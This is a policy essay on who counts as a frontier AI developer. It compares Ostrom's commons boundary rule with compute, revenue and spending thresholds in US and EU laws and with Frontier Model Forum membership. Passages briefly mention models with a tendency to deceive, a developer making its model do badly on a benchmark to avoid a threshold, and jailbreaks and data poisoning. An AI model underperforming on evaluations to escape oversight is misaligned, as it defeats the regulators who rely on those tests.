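# Who counts as a frontier AI developer, and whether anyone can control entry

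## Ostrom's boundary rule and what it asks of AI developers

A frontier AI developer is an organisation that trains general-purpose AI models at or near the most capable level of their time. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are examples, and other companies join the leading group or fall behind it within months. Governments that want to regulate these developers, and developers that want to agree on safety rules among themselves, have to say which organisations they mean. They then have to decide what to do about the organisations that don't qualify, and about those that will qualify next year.

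People who share natural resources faced this problem long ago. A common-pool resource, such as a fishery, a pasture or an irrigation system, is one that many people use, where each person's use leaves less for the rest and keeping people out is difficult. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom (1990), in *Governing the Commons*, gathered cases in which the users made and applied their own rules and kept the resource productive, in some places for centuries. Until the 1980s, many scholars had assumed that users would ruin such a resource unless a government took charge of it or someone divided it into private property. Ostrom drew eight "design principles" from the self-governing groups, and the first, the clear-boundaries principle, is about entry.

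### The users and the resource

Under Ostrom's boundary rule, a lasting group defines both which individuals or households may take from the resource and where the resource begins and ends. She saw this as a first step in organising, because while either boundary is vague, nobody knows what they are managing or for whom.

Ostrom argued that open access weakens people's incentive to look after a shared resource. A farmer who spends a week repairing a canal benefits only later, and has less reason to do the work if outsiders can take that benefit. If enough outsiders arrive, they may destroy the resource altogether. Ostrom explained this using the discount rate, the rate at which people mark down future gains against present ones. When demand is high and anyone can enter, that rate moves towards 100 per cent. Fishers, for example, then give almost no weight to next year's catch, and each does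 best by taking as much as possible today, whatever the others do.

A closed boundary is not enough, because a small closed group can still overfish. Most of the other principles cover how the group manages the resource within that boundary. Rules should fit local conditions, and the people who live under them should have a say in changing them. Users, or guards who answer to them, watch for cheating. Penalties start small and increase for repeat offences, and disputes get a quick, cheap hearing. Outside governments leave the group free to organise, and where the resource is part of a larger system, small groups form part of larger ones.

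### A pasture in Switzerland and a beach in Sri Lanka

Törbel is a village of about 600 people in the Swiss canton of Valais, and Ostrom took its history from Robert Netting's work. On 1 February 1483 the residents signed articles founding an association to regulate their high pasture, forests and waste land. Under village law, an outsider who bought land in Törbel gained no right to the commons. The existing holders of land and water rights decided whom to admit. Ostrom's rule also requires the resource itself to have defined boundaries, and an inventory of 1507 listed the limits of the communal land.

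A 1517 rule also capped use by barring citizens from sending more cows up the mountain in summer than they could feed over the winter. The local official who fined violators kept half of each fine. Cheating was hard because herdsmen tended all the cows together and each family's cows were counted to work out its share of the cheese. Netting, writing in the 1970s, found the rule still in force.

Mawelle, a fishing village at the southern tip of Sri Lanka, had good rules too, but Ostrom classed it as a failure. Its fishers used beach seines, half-mile nets that took at least eight men to haul in. The beach had room for only two at once, so the owners launched in a fixed sequence that gave every net a turn at the best spot and the best hour. Paul Alexander, whose fieldwork Ostrom relied on, saw no dispute over the launching order in two years, though the village was otherwise quite violent.

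The fishers could not stop new nets from joining the queue, and families gained by adding them. Each net had eight equal shares, so 20 nets made 160 shares, and a man with one share received 1/160 of the annual catch. If his two sons split that share, each got 1/320. If one son instead helped to build a twenty-first net and took a share in it, each got 1/168. The family's income nearly doubled, while every other shareholder lost about 5 per cent.

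A national law of 1933 limited the nets to those already in use, and Mawelle registered 32, but officials did not enforce the limit. A new road and an ice factory opened the market for fresh fish, prices rose fourfold between 1938 and 1941, and by 1945 the village had 71 nets. In 1946, after several petitions from the fishers, the government's agent agreed to hold the number at 77. That slowed the growth, and the village added only seven more nets over the next two decades. But in 1964 an entrepreneur named David Mahattea took his case for more nets to the local member of parliament, and the district revenue officer, who had first refused, relented. A rival faction leader also got permission for more nets, by backing the opposition's candidate. Together the two men added 24 nets, for a total of 108.

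The established owners then tried to use the rotation to keep newcomers out. One family held shares in both net 84 and net 1. When net 84's turn came, the family launched net 1 instead and restarted the cycle, so the newcomers' nets, numbered from 85, never got a turn. This worked until 1966, when it led to a brawl at sea, and the police stayed for weeks to make sure the new nets were included. By 1971 the average net went out seven times a year, on a beach that could have kept 20 or 30 nets in full use.

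Ostrom was clear that the fishers knew what each extra net cost them and that most of them wanted the limit. They lacked the authority to enforce it, and the officials who had that authority traded it for votes and perhaps bribes.

In Ostrom's comparison of the book's cases, all six entries that she rated robust had clear boundaries, and four of the five that she rated failures did not. The fifth failure, the Kirindi Oya irrigation project in Sri Lanka, had clear boundaries but met none of the other principles, and farmers there flooded their own fields and stole water with impunity. The six successes are weaker evidence than they seem, because Ostrom had derived the principles from five of them. She called her list of principles "quite speculative" and would not yet say that any item on it was necessary.

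### What later studies found

*A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás, 2010) collected 91 studies from the twenty years after Ostrom's book that evaluated her principles, whether or not they mentioned them by name. Two coders scored each study from 1 (highly unsupportive) to 5 (highly supportive), and the lower score stood when they disagreed. The average was 3.73, a little short of "moderately supportive". The 46 detailed case studies averaged 3.85 and the nine purely theoretical papers averaged 2.33, so much of the resistance to Ostrom came from theoretical argument rather than fieldwork.

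Cox and colleagues also coded 77 individual cases as successes or failures, where the source gave enough information to judge, and noted which principles each case satisfied. They coded the two halves of the boundary rule separately, and the results for each were rather different.

| | Successes with a clear boundary | Failures with a clear boundary | Strength of association (0 = none, 1 = perfect) |
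|---|---|---|---|
| Who the users are | 31 of 33 | 8 of 30 | 0.69 |
| Where the resource ends | 22 of 26 | 9 of 16 | 0.31 |

The result for users would be very unlikely to arise by chance (p < 0.0001), while the result for the resource is only just significant at the usual 5 per cent level (p = 0.049). Knowing who counts as a user seems to matter more than knowing exactly where the fishing ground ends.

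I would be wrong to read the table as proof of cause, and so would anyone else who uses it.

A well-run group may find it easier to keep a list of its members. The coders also left a principle blank when a case's author had not discussed it, and an author who admired a fishery may have been more likely to describe its boundaries as clear. All of these cases concern communities that manage a natural resource, which are quite different from a handful of technology companies.

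The boundary rule also drew more criticism than any other principle in the review, most of it theoretical. The main complaint is that real boundaries are often fuzzy and need to be. In 1999, Turner objected that in communities that combine farming and herding, access rules change with politics and territories shift. Ruddle described boundaries where a group's rights fade gradually with distance. According to Niamir-Fuller, herding groups in the Sahel share overlapping zones and negotiate entry case by case. Cox and colleagues point out that these critics were not asking for unrestricted access. The Sahelian herders still know whom to ask for entry. A fuzzy boundary can work where the parties meet often enough to settle doubtful cases.

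### A right to use and a right to exclude

Mawelle's fishers had the right to fish but no effective right to exclude others. Schlager and Ostrom's *Property-Rights Regimes and Natural Resources*, published two years after Ostrom's book, expanded this distinction into a scale. People at the bottom may enter a resource and take from it. Those at the next level may also make rules for its use, those above them may also decide who gets in, and those at the top may also sell or lease those powers.

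| Position | Enter and take | Make rules for use | Decide who enters | Sell or lease those powers | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authorised user | yes | no | no | no | Alaskan salmon fishers with a state permit |
| Claimant | yes | yes | no | no | Net fishers of Jambudwip, India |
| Proprietor | yes | yes | yes | no | Lagoon cooperative at Ayvalik-Haylazli, Turkey |
| Owner | yes | yes | yes | yes | Lobster cooperative of Ascension Bay, Mexico |

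Claimants can write excellent rules, but the rules work only while nobody else wants to enter. The fishers of Valença in Brazil divided their estuary by type of gear and drew lots for the best places. This worked for decades because no outsiders wanted to fish there. Then the Brazilian government arranged bank loans for nylon nets. The established fishers did not qualify, but wealthier people nearby did, and they hired crews with no fishing experience to fish the estuary. Shootings followed, then overfishing, and eventually no fishers were left.

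Developers that agree on common safety rules closely resemble claimants. They can decide how to train and test their own models, but the agreement doesn't give them a say over who else may train one.

A group can enforce a right to exclude others without the law's backing. In Maine, anyone with a state licence could legally catch lobster along the coast, yet until about 1920 the lobstermen of each harbour kept their own territory by cutting the ropes on intruders' traps. Motors then let boats travel further and go out in worse weather, and in the south of the state, crews from the inner bays pushed into open water. The crews already there decided that a permanent war over traps would be worse than sharing. The law had not changed, but motors had made their territory too hard to defend. Some northern villages kept defending theirs. Researchers compared three defended grounds with three undefended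 neighbours and found that the defended ones yielded 60 per cent more lobsters per trap. Their fishers also earned $22,929 a year against $16,449, although the income figures come from only 27 people.

### Four tests for a group of developers

These cases suggest four tests for any group of AI developers, whether a government or the developers themselves set its boundary: can the group define who belongs, detect newcomers, exclude them, and bind them to its rules?

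Defining members was easy in Törbel, where everyone knew who was a citizen. It is harder when people can anticipate the definition and adjust to it. When Canada began to license fishing, many people who were not fishing took out licences in case the government later closed the list. Ostrom reports that Newfoundland's register grew from 15,351 fishers in 1974 to 35,080 in 1980, at a time when one researcher put the number actually fishing at 11,197. If membership brings duties, AI developers have the opposite incentive and may prefer to stay just below any threshold a law sets.

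Fishers can easily spot newcomers to a fishery because boats and half-mile beach nets are in plain view. But a company can train a model inside a rented data centre, and its competitors may not learn of it until the company releases the model.

Identifying newcomers is of limited use without the power to refuse them entry. Turkey required fishers to hold licences but did not limit the number it issued, and trawlers, charter boats and weekend anglers filled the fishing grounds at Bodrum.

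After entry, members have to be bound to the rules. In the lasting groups Ostrom studied, members watch one another, and fines are surprisingly low because most people comply as long as they can see that others do too. This requires regular contact and some authority that outsiders respect. A state programme, meaning an effort to build advanced AI that a government runs, funds or directs, is hard to bind because no village council or national regulator has authority over a foreign government.

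A group can pass some of these tests and fail others. Mawelle had a register of nets and could count every one on the beach, but it failed the test of exclusion.

### Exclusion from a group and exclusion from an activity

In the fisheries and on the Swiss pasture, the people who used the resource were the members of the group. Members of the Ayvalik-Haylazli cooperative patrol their lagoon, because keeping outsiders off the water prevents them from fishing there, and in 1983 they caught three outside boats.

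A group of AI developers may well be able to deny membership to a company without being able to stop it from building AI. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers, can turn down an applicant, but the applicant still has its engineers, computers and customers. It can go ahead with its next training run, without the duties that members have accepted.

This reverses some of the incentives. Törbel's citizens gained by keeping their number small, because every extra cow ate grass that theirs could have eaten. But a group formed to prevent dangerous mistakes has reason to want a capable newcomer inside, where its rules apply. Expulsion is also a much weaker threat. A herdsman banished from the commons could lose his livelihood, while an expelled developer loses whatever the group offered, such as shared information or a good name with regulators, which is unlikely to be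 worth as much as the freedom to build.

Whether anyone can exclude a developer from the activity itself depends on how the developer gets its model. Training one from scratch is the expensive way. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). A common rule of thumb for standard designs puts it at six times the number of parameters (the model's adjustable values) times the number of word fragments the model trains on. A model with 200 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion fragments therefore takes about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. Training on that scale needs thousands of specialised chips, which a government might hope to count or withhold. Several laws already use a fixed amount of training compute as their threshold.

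A newcomer can skip most of that expense by starting from an open-weight model. The weights are the model's trained parameters, and once a developer publishes them, anyone with suitable hardware can run the model, modify it or train it further. Copies spread, and the developer cannot recall them.

Distillation can also give a newcomer some of a strong model's capability at a fraction of the cost of training from scratch, even when the strong model's weights are secret. The newcomer sends the strong model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. The company that runs the strong model can close the accounts involved if it notices them among its ordinary customers.

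## The view that law can draw the line

Legislators can impose duties on developers without their consent, whereas a group that developers form themselves can bind only those that choose to join. A law can attach duties to a description, such as having trained a model with more than a set amount of compute. Every developer in the jurisdiction that fits the description then has those duties, even if the legislators had never heard of the company when they passed the law.

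A general threshold could avoid a problem that arose in Mawelle, where officials tried to limit fishing using a register of existing nets. Every new net needed its own decision, so ambitious men could lobby to have theirs approved. With a threshold, a newcomer either crosses the line or doesn't, so there is no individual decision to lobby for, though companies can still lobby over where the line goes.

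A law of this kind can let new companies build powerful AI and hold all of them to the same rules. Supporters disagree mainly about whether the law should define which models it covers or which companies.

### Training compute as a first filter

In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) argue for drawing the line by the amount of compute used to train a model. Models trained with more compute make smaller prediction errors, a pattern called a scaling law. Models with smaller errors tend to do better at practical tasks, and more capable models can do more damage, partly because people can misuse them in more ways and partly because more people rely on them. Heim and Koessler accept that each of these links is loose, and they call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk.

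Supporters of this view prefer training compute to better proxies for practical reasons. A developer can calculate it from the number of chips, their speed and the running time. One Nvidia A100, a chip widely used for training in the early 2020s, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at its rated speed, so a run of 10^26 would take 10,000 of them about a year. A project of that size needs a budget and a plan, so a regulator can have the figure before training begins, whereas tests for dangerous capabilities can't be run until there is a model. The cloud company that rents out the chips can also check the figure without seeing the developer's code or data.

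Training runs that use more compute also cost more. Heim and Koessler estimate that a 10^25 run costs about $7 million and a 10^26 run about $70 million, so a high threshold exempts universities and most small firms. The actual cost is higher, because they assumed a rather optimistic rental price of $1.80 an hour for an Nvidia H100, a newer chip, and left out staff and experiments.

Heim and Koessler also argue that a developer that stays under a compute limit by training less, with the same methods, ends up with a weaker model. By contrast, a developer could stay under a limit on benchmark scores by making its model do badly on that benchmark, and lose little. Better algorithms let developers achieve more with the same compute over time, but Heim and Koessler regard that as ordinary progress, which regulators should handle by updating the threshold.

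Because compute is a crude measure, Heim and Koessler want it to trigger only light or reversible duties. A developer above the threshold would notify the government, test the model and assess the risks, and regulators would use the results to decide what safeguards the model needs. They could then drop any precautions that turned out to be unnecessary. Other regulators already work this way. The US Environmental Protection Agency begins some ecological risk assessments by checking whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration, and studies the site more closely only if it does. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to assess their systemic risks once they have 45 million monthly users in the EU. Heim and Koessler think most rules about AI should ignore compute altogether, because a biased hiring tool, for example, is a problem at any size.

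Where a government sets the compute threshold depends on which mistake it would rather make. A threshold above the best existing models lets regulators concentrate on the few that might have abilities nobody has seen, but they may miss a dangerous model that already exists. A threshold at the level of the best existing models lets officials check companies' own safety claims. A lower threshold gives a margin of safety but burdens many developers whose models later prove harmless. In 2024 the American threshold of 10^26 operations was above the frontier, and the European threshold of 10^25 was roughly at it.

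One of their recommendations is now outdated. They advised regulators to count only pre-training, the long first run in which a model learns from a very large body of data, because later adjustments usually added about 1 per cent to the total, and 14 per cent in the largest ordinary case they knew of. Within a year, industry observers estimated that later training made up 10 to 20 per cent of the total and expected that share to grow.

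### Covering the company

That estimate comes from Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025). *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* recommends that legislators use an entity-based threshold, which is set by features of the company. Its main example of the alternative, a threshold based on the model, was California's SB 1047. The bill would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP at a compute cost of at least $100 million, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

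The same month, OpenAI released its first o1 models, which were trained through reinforcement learning (training that rewards good answers) to reason at length before replying. They did much better than earlier models at mathematics and coding, and improved further with more computing time per question. Even a small version, o1-mini, outperformed many leading models at coding, yet Ball and Ramakrishnan thought it almost certainly fell below SB 1047's threshold. A threshold on training compute excludes the computing a model does after training.

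They also doubted that anyone could count training compute unambiguously. Developers often train a model on text that another model has generated, and a legislature would have to say whether the compute used to generate that text counts. It would also have to say whether to count work repeated when a training run fails and restarts from a saved copy. If a future model keeps learning while customers use it, every operation it performs for them might count as training. Legislatures could answer these questions, but states could answer them differently, and a company near the threshold has reason to press for whichever answers keep it below.

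This weakens Heim and Koessler's point about evasion, because a developer can count less of its training compute without giving up the capability it would lose by training less.

Ball and Ramakrishnan were wary of the alternative, a law that covers models based on the danger itself, such as a strong tendency to deceive people. Researchers don't agree on how to measure such tendencies, and a developer that would take on legal duties by finding one has a reason not to look. The public depends on these developers for most of what it knows about the risks.

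Some risks come from how a company operates rather than from any single model. A company may guard an algorithm badly and let a foreign government steal it, or hire someone who sabotages its security systems. It may run dozens of small models together, none of which crosses a threshold alone. Ball and Ramakrishnan compared AI companies with banks, whose products change quickly and can become unsafe overnight if the bank's procedures fail. American law regulates many financial institutions as institutions, with duties that depend partly on size. It regulates medicines one product at a time, which works because a drug takes years to develop and doesn't change after it leaves the factory.

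Their sample clause covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on research and development of broadly capable AI in the previous calendar year, or who plans to spend that much in the current one. They offered the figure as an illustration. Because the clause counts planned spending, it covers a rich newcomer before it has trained anything. The list of companies that spend on this scale also changes more slowly than the list of leading models, and a spending threshold is easier for legislators without technical training to understand.

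A company might try to avoid regulation by dividing its spending among subsidiaries. Courts and regulators have long dealt with this tactic in banking, labour and bankruptcy law. Ball and Ramakrishnan expected it to be especially obvious in an industry with five to ten American firms at the frontier. Under one of the tests in a separate draft statute by Ball, two companies are affiliates if either controls at least 25 per cent of the other's voting interests.

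Spending can be hard to measure too. Ball's draft counts only spending "predominantly attributable" to frontier AI research and development and leaves out some general overheads. Two accountants could disagree about how to treat a data centre that trains models at night and serves customers by day. Courts would still have to settle disputes over what to include, but they have much more practice with accounts than with training runs.

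The more serious objection is that dangerous capabilities may spread to companies that spend very little. If a cheap model could help someone make a biological weapon, a $1 billion threshold would not cover its developer. Ball and Ramakrishnan conceded this and said they had no very good answer for AI systems behind the frontier. They still thought the largest developers would need rules of their own, because new kinds of risk would probably appear among them first.

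A legislature can combine these approaches. Ball and Ramakrishnan themselves suggested, as a sensible intermediate step, a law that identifies companies by the compute they have used and then regulates how the whole company behaves. The *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Rishi Bommasani, Scott Singer and colleagues wrote for a working group that Newsom had convened, also favoured combinations. It described generic company-level thresholds as generally undesirable at the time, and compute as the most attractive cost-based measure, preferably used alongside others. It called thresholds based on risk evaluations or on a model's observed effects promising, but both had practical problems.

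### The definitions side by side

Most of the American laws and bills now combine a compute threshold with a test of revenue or spending. The threshold defines who is a frontier developer, and the second test subjects the larger ones to heavier duties.

| Law or bill | Compute line | Revenue or spending line | Does planned training count? | Can a developer rebut coverage? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023, revoked January 2025) | Over 10^26 operations; over 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data | None | Yes, companies had to report planned activity | No |
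| EU AI Act (2024) | Over 10^25 FLOP creates a presumption of "high impact capabilities" | None | Yes, a provider must notify if its model will cross | Yes |
| California SB 53 (2025) | Over 10^26 operations | "Large" developers: over $500 million revenue in the previous year | Yes, once training has begun | No |
| New York RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | Over 10^26 operations and over $100 million compute cost; or distilled from such a model for over $5 million | Over $100 million in total compute costs for training frontier models | The definition rested on models already trained | No |
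| New York RAISE Act, as amended in March 2026 | Over 10^26 operations | "Large" developers: over $500 million annual revenue | Yes, once training has begun | No |
| FRONTIER Act (federal bill, July 2026) | Over 10^26 operations | "Large": over $50 million revenue and at least $1 billion AI spending in 36 months. "Very large": over $5 billion and at least $10 billion | Yes, once training has begun | No |

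Tam notes in *United States* that California's law has applied since January 2026, New York's takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois's law, SB 315, adds annual independent compliance audits from 2028. The *Section-by-Section Summary* of the FRONTIER Act, from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, lists all three as closely related state laws on frontier safety.

The EU definition works differently from the American ones. Under Article 3(64), a model has high-impact capabilities if it can match or exceed "the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models", so the threshold moves with the best models. Article 51 presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has such capabilities. The provider of a model above that figure can argue under Article 52 that it poses no systemic risk, and the European Commission can classify a model below the figure as posing systemic risk,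 using criteria that include the number of users and the quality of the training data. Heim and Koessler read the Act as targeting whichever models are at the frontier at any given time, which would oblige the Commission to keep the figure up to date.

The American laws define a frontier model by a fixed compute threshold. That gives developers more certainty, but a developer whose model crosses the threshold and turns out to be harmless can't ask for an exemption. This is easier to defend because the duties at the lowest tier are modest. In California, every frontier developer must publish a report when it releases a new frontier model and must report serious safety incidents. Only large frontier developers must also publish a framework for assessing and managing catastrophic risks.

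New York's definition changed a great deal without much public notice. Under the version that the legislature passed in June 2025, a model distilled from a frontier model could itself count as one. The amendments of March 2026 dropped that clause and replaced the test of compute costs with California's test of revenue. This brought the two states into agreement but removed the only American provision that named distillation.

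The federal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), has no distillation clause either. It counts the original training run plus any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other substantial modification that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". This goes against Heim and Koessler's advice and closely follows California's wording. The definition doesn't settle whether a small company becomes a frontier developer by spending a few thousand dollars to fine-tune an open-weight model that someone else trained with 1.5 × 10^26 operations. The company does become one if the original run counts towards its total, but it falls far below the threshold if only its own work counts. A regulator or a court would have to choose between these readings.

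The federal bill and California's law measure a developer's size differently, which matters for big companies outside the AI industry. A supermarket chain with $10 billion in annual sales that spent $100 million training one very large model would be a large frontier developer in California, because the law there counts revenue of every kind. Under the federal bill, it would stay in the lowest tier until its spending on AI reached $1 billion over three years. The bill's test seems to fit its purpose better, since revenue from other businesses doesn't make a company's model more dangerous.

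### Where the federal bills stand

The proposed federal threshold changed within seven weeks. In June 2026 Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, published a discussion draft of a wider AI bill that defined large frontier developers by annual revenue of more than $500 million, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on 23 July, used the spending tiers instead. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* quotes Scott Franklin, a Republican cosponsor, as saying that the bill focused "only on the handful of companies" at the frontier. That description fits the upper tiers, but the lowest tier has no revenue or spending test and covers anyone whose training run crosses the compute line.

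If Congress passed the bill as introduced, states could no longer impose new duties on frontier developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reporting. A single national definition would largely replace the three state laws. That would end the differences between them, but a mistake in the federal threshold would apply everywhere. The bill would let officials raise the thresholds by regulation but not lower them.

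*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and perhaps a floor vote in December. The midterm elections then gave Democrats majorities in both chambers from January. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that by 1 December Trahan was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. Her new version would override only those state laws that are weaker than the federal one. Any bill that Congress has not passed when the new members take their seats has to start again.

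Anthropic has sent members of Congress a draft bill that draws the line differently. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the framework behind it would cover a company that trains very large models if its yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or its yearly AI research budget exceeds $1 billion. The rules would apply to Anthropic, so it has an interest in which companies they cover.

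Pramila Jayapal, a Democratic congresswoman, has proposed something much closer to a right to exclude. Under her framework, an AI company worth $1 billion or more would need Congress to approve its charter, and a smaller one would need approval from a new federal authority. A company without a charter could not lawfully operate. But Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) points out that the framework does not define "AI company". A licensing authority would need to know whom it was refusing, as Ostrom's village associations did.

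### Four developers under six definitions

Four invented companies show how far the definitions differ. The example assumes that 10^26 operations of compute cost $70 million, a figure from Heim and Koessler.

- **The incumbent** trained its latest model with 4 × 10^26 FLOP, for about $280 million. It earned $30 billion last year and has spent $40 billion on AI development in three years.
- **The start-up** has investors but no revenue. It has spent $2 billion in three years, $1.5 billion of it last year, and has just released a model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP (about $140 million) as a free trial in America and Europe.
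- **The foreign open-weight developer** trained its model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, for about $35 million. Anyone can download the weights, and the company also sells access to the model online. It earns $200 million a year and has spent $600 million on AI development in three years.
- **The distiller** trained a small model on the incumbent's answers with 8 × 10^24 FLOP, for about $5.6 million. It earns $20 million a year.

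| | Incumbent | Start-up | Foreign open-weight developer | Distiller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | Covered | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| EU AI Act | Presumed systemic risk | Presumed systemic risk | Presumed systemic risk | No presumption on its own compute |
| California SB 53 | Large developer | Frontier developer, lighter duties | Not covered | Not covered |
| RAISE Act as passed in 2025 | Large developer | Large developer | Not covered | Its model is covered, the company is not |
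| FRONTIER Act | Very large developer | Frontier developer, lightest duties | Not covered | Not covered |
| Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample clause | Covered | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |

Every definition covers the incumbent. The start-up is a harder case, although it has trained a model twice as large as the American threshold requires and has spent $2 billion. In California it escapes the heavier duties because it has no revenue. The amended New York law uses the same revenue threshold, so the start-up isn't a large developer there either. The FRONTIER Act adds a spending test, but a developer must meet both that and the revenue test, so the start-up stays in the lowest tier until it has earned more than $50 million in a three-year period. It would have to publish a report about the model and disclose serious incidents, but nobody could require it to publish a plan for managing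 catastrophic risks. If meeting either test were enough, as in Anthropic's framework, the start-up would move up to the "large" tier, and would have to publish such a plan and hire an independent auditor every year. It would still escape the continuous outside assessment that the bill reserves for very large developers. Ball and Ramakrishnan's clause also covers the start-up, and would have covered it before it trained anything if it planned to spend enough.

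Heavy paperwork could stop new companies from challenging the incumbents. That is a good reason to leave a start-up alone if it has 20 employees and a small grant, but a much weaker one if it can spend $1.5 billion in a year.

Only the EU covers the foreign open-weight developer, because the EU's compute threshold is a tenth of the one in California and the federal bill. The developer's nationality and its decision to publish the weights play no part in this difference. If its next model used four times as much compute, or 2 × 10^26 FLOP, the company would also meet the other two compute tests.

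A developer that distills another company's frontier model is the hardest to classify. New York's original clause would have made its model a frontier model, because it was distilled from one and cost more than $5 million. But the law's duties applied only to large developers, which had to have spent more than $100 million on compute for frontier models. The clause would have covered the small models that large developers distill from their own, but not the model of a distiller that spent less than $100 million, so removing it weakened the law less than it might appear.

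In Europe, whether the distiller crosses the line of 10^25 FLOP depends on which computation counts. Recital 111 of the AI Act, part of the explanatory text before the articles, includes the computation used to generate synthetic data in the total. Suppose the incumbent used 3 × 10^24 FLOP to produce the answers that the distiller trained on. Adding this to the distiller's own 8 × 10^24 gives 1.1 × 10^25, just over the line. But the distiller may have no way of knowing the incumbent's figure, because the work took place on another company's computers. The Commission could also disregard compute if the small model proved as capable as the best ones, but someone would first have to test it.

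### A developer in another country

Each of these definitions applies only where it is law. If California puts heavy duties on large developers, a company can train its models in a country that has no such law. American companies may then complain of costs that their foreign rivals avoid, and the most careless developer may be beyond any regulator's reach.

Supporters reply that a government can set conditions for access to its market. The EU AI Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based and whether or not it charges. The U.S. House bill covers entities that operate in "interstate or foreign commerce". Its civil penalties reach $1 million per violation per day, and $10 million for breaking an emergency order to suspend or restrict a model, according to the office of Rep. Lori Trahan. A foreign company with many paying customers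 in America or Europe has a strong reason to comply, even if it has no office there. Drug and car makers already accept such conditions when they export.

The threat of being shut out of a market is weaker when the market is less attractive to developers. If a small country set strict conditions, developers might choose not to sell there. A developer that serves only its home market or works for its own government has little to lose from being shut out of foreign markets.

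Open weights weaken the threat further. European regulators could fine the foreign developer in the example or make it stop selling online access to its model there, but European users would keep the copies they had already downloaded. A government could reach those copies only by regulating the people who hold them. Ball and Ramakrishnan considered such limits on use and possession for a world in which dangerous capabilities had spread widely. They saw serious risks to personal liberty and doubted that the limits would work without intensive cooperation between governments.

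## The view that leading developers can set their own membership

Some leading developers would rather decide for themselves who counts as a frontier developer. They would agree on safety rules, test their models against those rules, and admit other companies as they reach the frontier. Such a self-governing group could work with or without government backing.

Hassabis, who runs Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, made the fullest public case in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* in July 2026. He argued that AI was advancing faster than people's understanding of it. Testing the best models takes rare specialists and a great deal of computing power, and he wanted a new standards body, funded mostly by industry, that could afford both. The US government has its own testing office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Bangladeshi newspaper Prothom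 Alo reports that people involved in the developers' plans doubt CAISI has the skills or money to test the most advanced models, though these people are hardly neutral.

Cooperation could also relieve some of the pressure to rush. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argued that competition may lead laboratories to neglect safety, and that laboratories could reduce the danger by testing models jointly, sharing information and pooling resources.

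Developers can also act before legislatures do. In Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), Hassabis said he hoped to have the body running within months, ideally before the end of the year. He added that the heads of the other major laboratories broadly agreed: "This is where the industry needs to go." Congress is slower, and in December one of the FRONTIER Act's two main sponsors was still rewriting it. A standards body could also revise its tests every few months, whereas changing a compute threshold requires a legal procedure.

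Törbel's villagers kept their number small, but Hassabis would recognise any organisation that built a good enough model as a "Frontier Lab".

### How a company joins the Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that developers set up in 2023, already has admission rules. These rules define a frontier model as a general-purpose model that outperforms "all other models that have been widely deployed for at least 12 months". This threshold is relative, so it moves with the best models instead of staying at a fixed figure such as 10^26 operations.

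Suppose the best model of March 2026 scored 60 on a set of tests, and a rival released one in September 2026 that scored 75. A newcomer that applied in April 2027 would only have to score more than 60, because the second model would have been out for just seven months. By October 2027 the second model would count too, and the newcomer would need more than 75.

The Forum chose this margin so that companies slightly behind the leaders could contribute to its work. The definition leaves some room for judgement, because a model can qualify on either ordinary benchmarks or assessments of dangerous capabilities, and it might pass one and fail the other. Anthropic released its Mythos model to a restricted group in April 2026. A model that most people can't use arguably isn't "widely deployed", so it wouldn't raise the standard that other developers must meet, however good it is.

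A frontier model isn't enough to get a company in. The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* lists three kinds of requirement:

- **Capability.** The company must show that it has the expertise and resources to develop frontier models or deploy them at scale.
- **Safety record.** It must publicly acknowledge that frontier models pose risks to public safety and society, and publish its guidelines for evaluating and reducing them. It must also show that it reviews safety throughout a model's life, that a review may delay or suspend a release, and that it supports safety research, including evaluations by outsiders.
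- **Contribution.** It must take part in the Forum's activities and help to fund its safety work for at least three years.

None of this depends on training compute, revenue or nationality. The distiller in the last section, which trained a small model on answers from a larger company's model, fell outside nearly every legal definition. Its model could meet the Forum's definition of a frontier model if it scored well enough, though the company would still have to prove its resources. The start-up that had spent $2 billion would probably meet the capability requirement, but it would need safety procedures and some evidence that it used them.

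In June 2025 the Forum had six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Their representatives make up its board, and their fees fund it. An applicant therefore depends on the goodwill of its competitors, much as a newcomer to Törbel depended on the existing holders of land and water rights.

A company outside the Frontier Model Forum misses some useful warnings and may have to discover for itself problems that members already know about. In March 2025 the members signed an agreement to share information about weaknesses in frontier models, threats to them and capabilities of concern. The Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists among the weaknesses "jailbreaks", or ways of getting round a model's safeguards, and the deliberate corruption of training data.

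### Pledges made in Seoul, Washington and Paris

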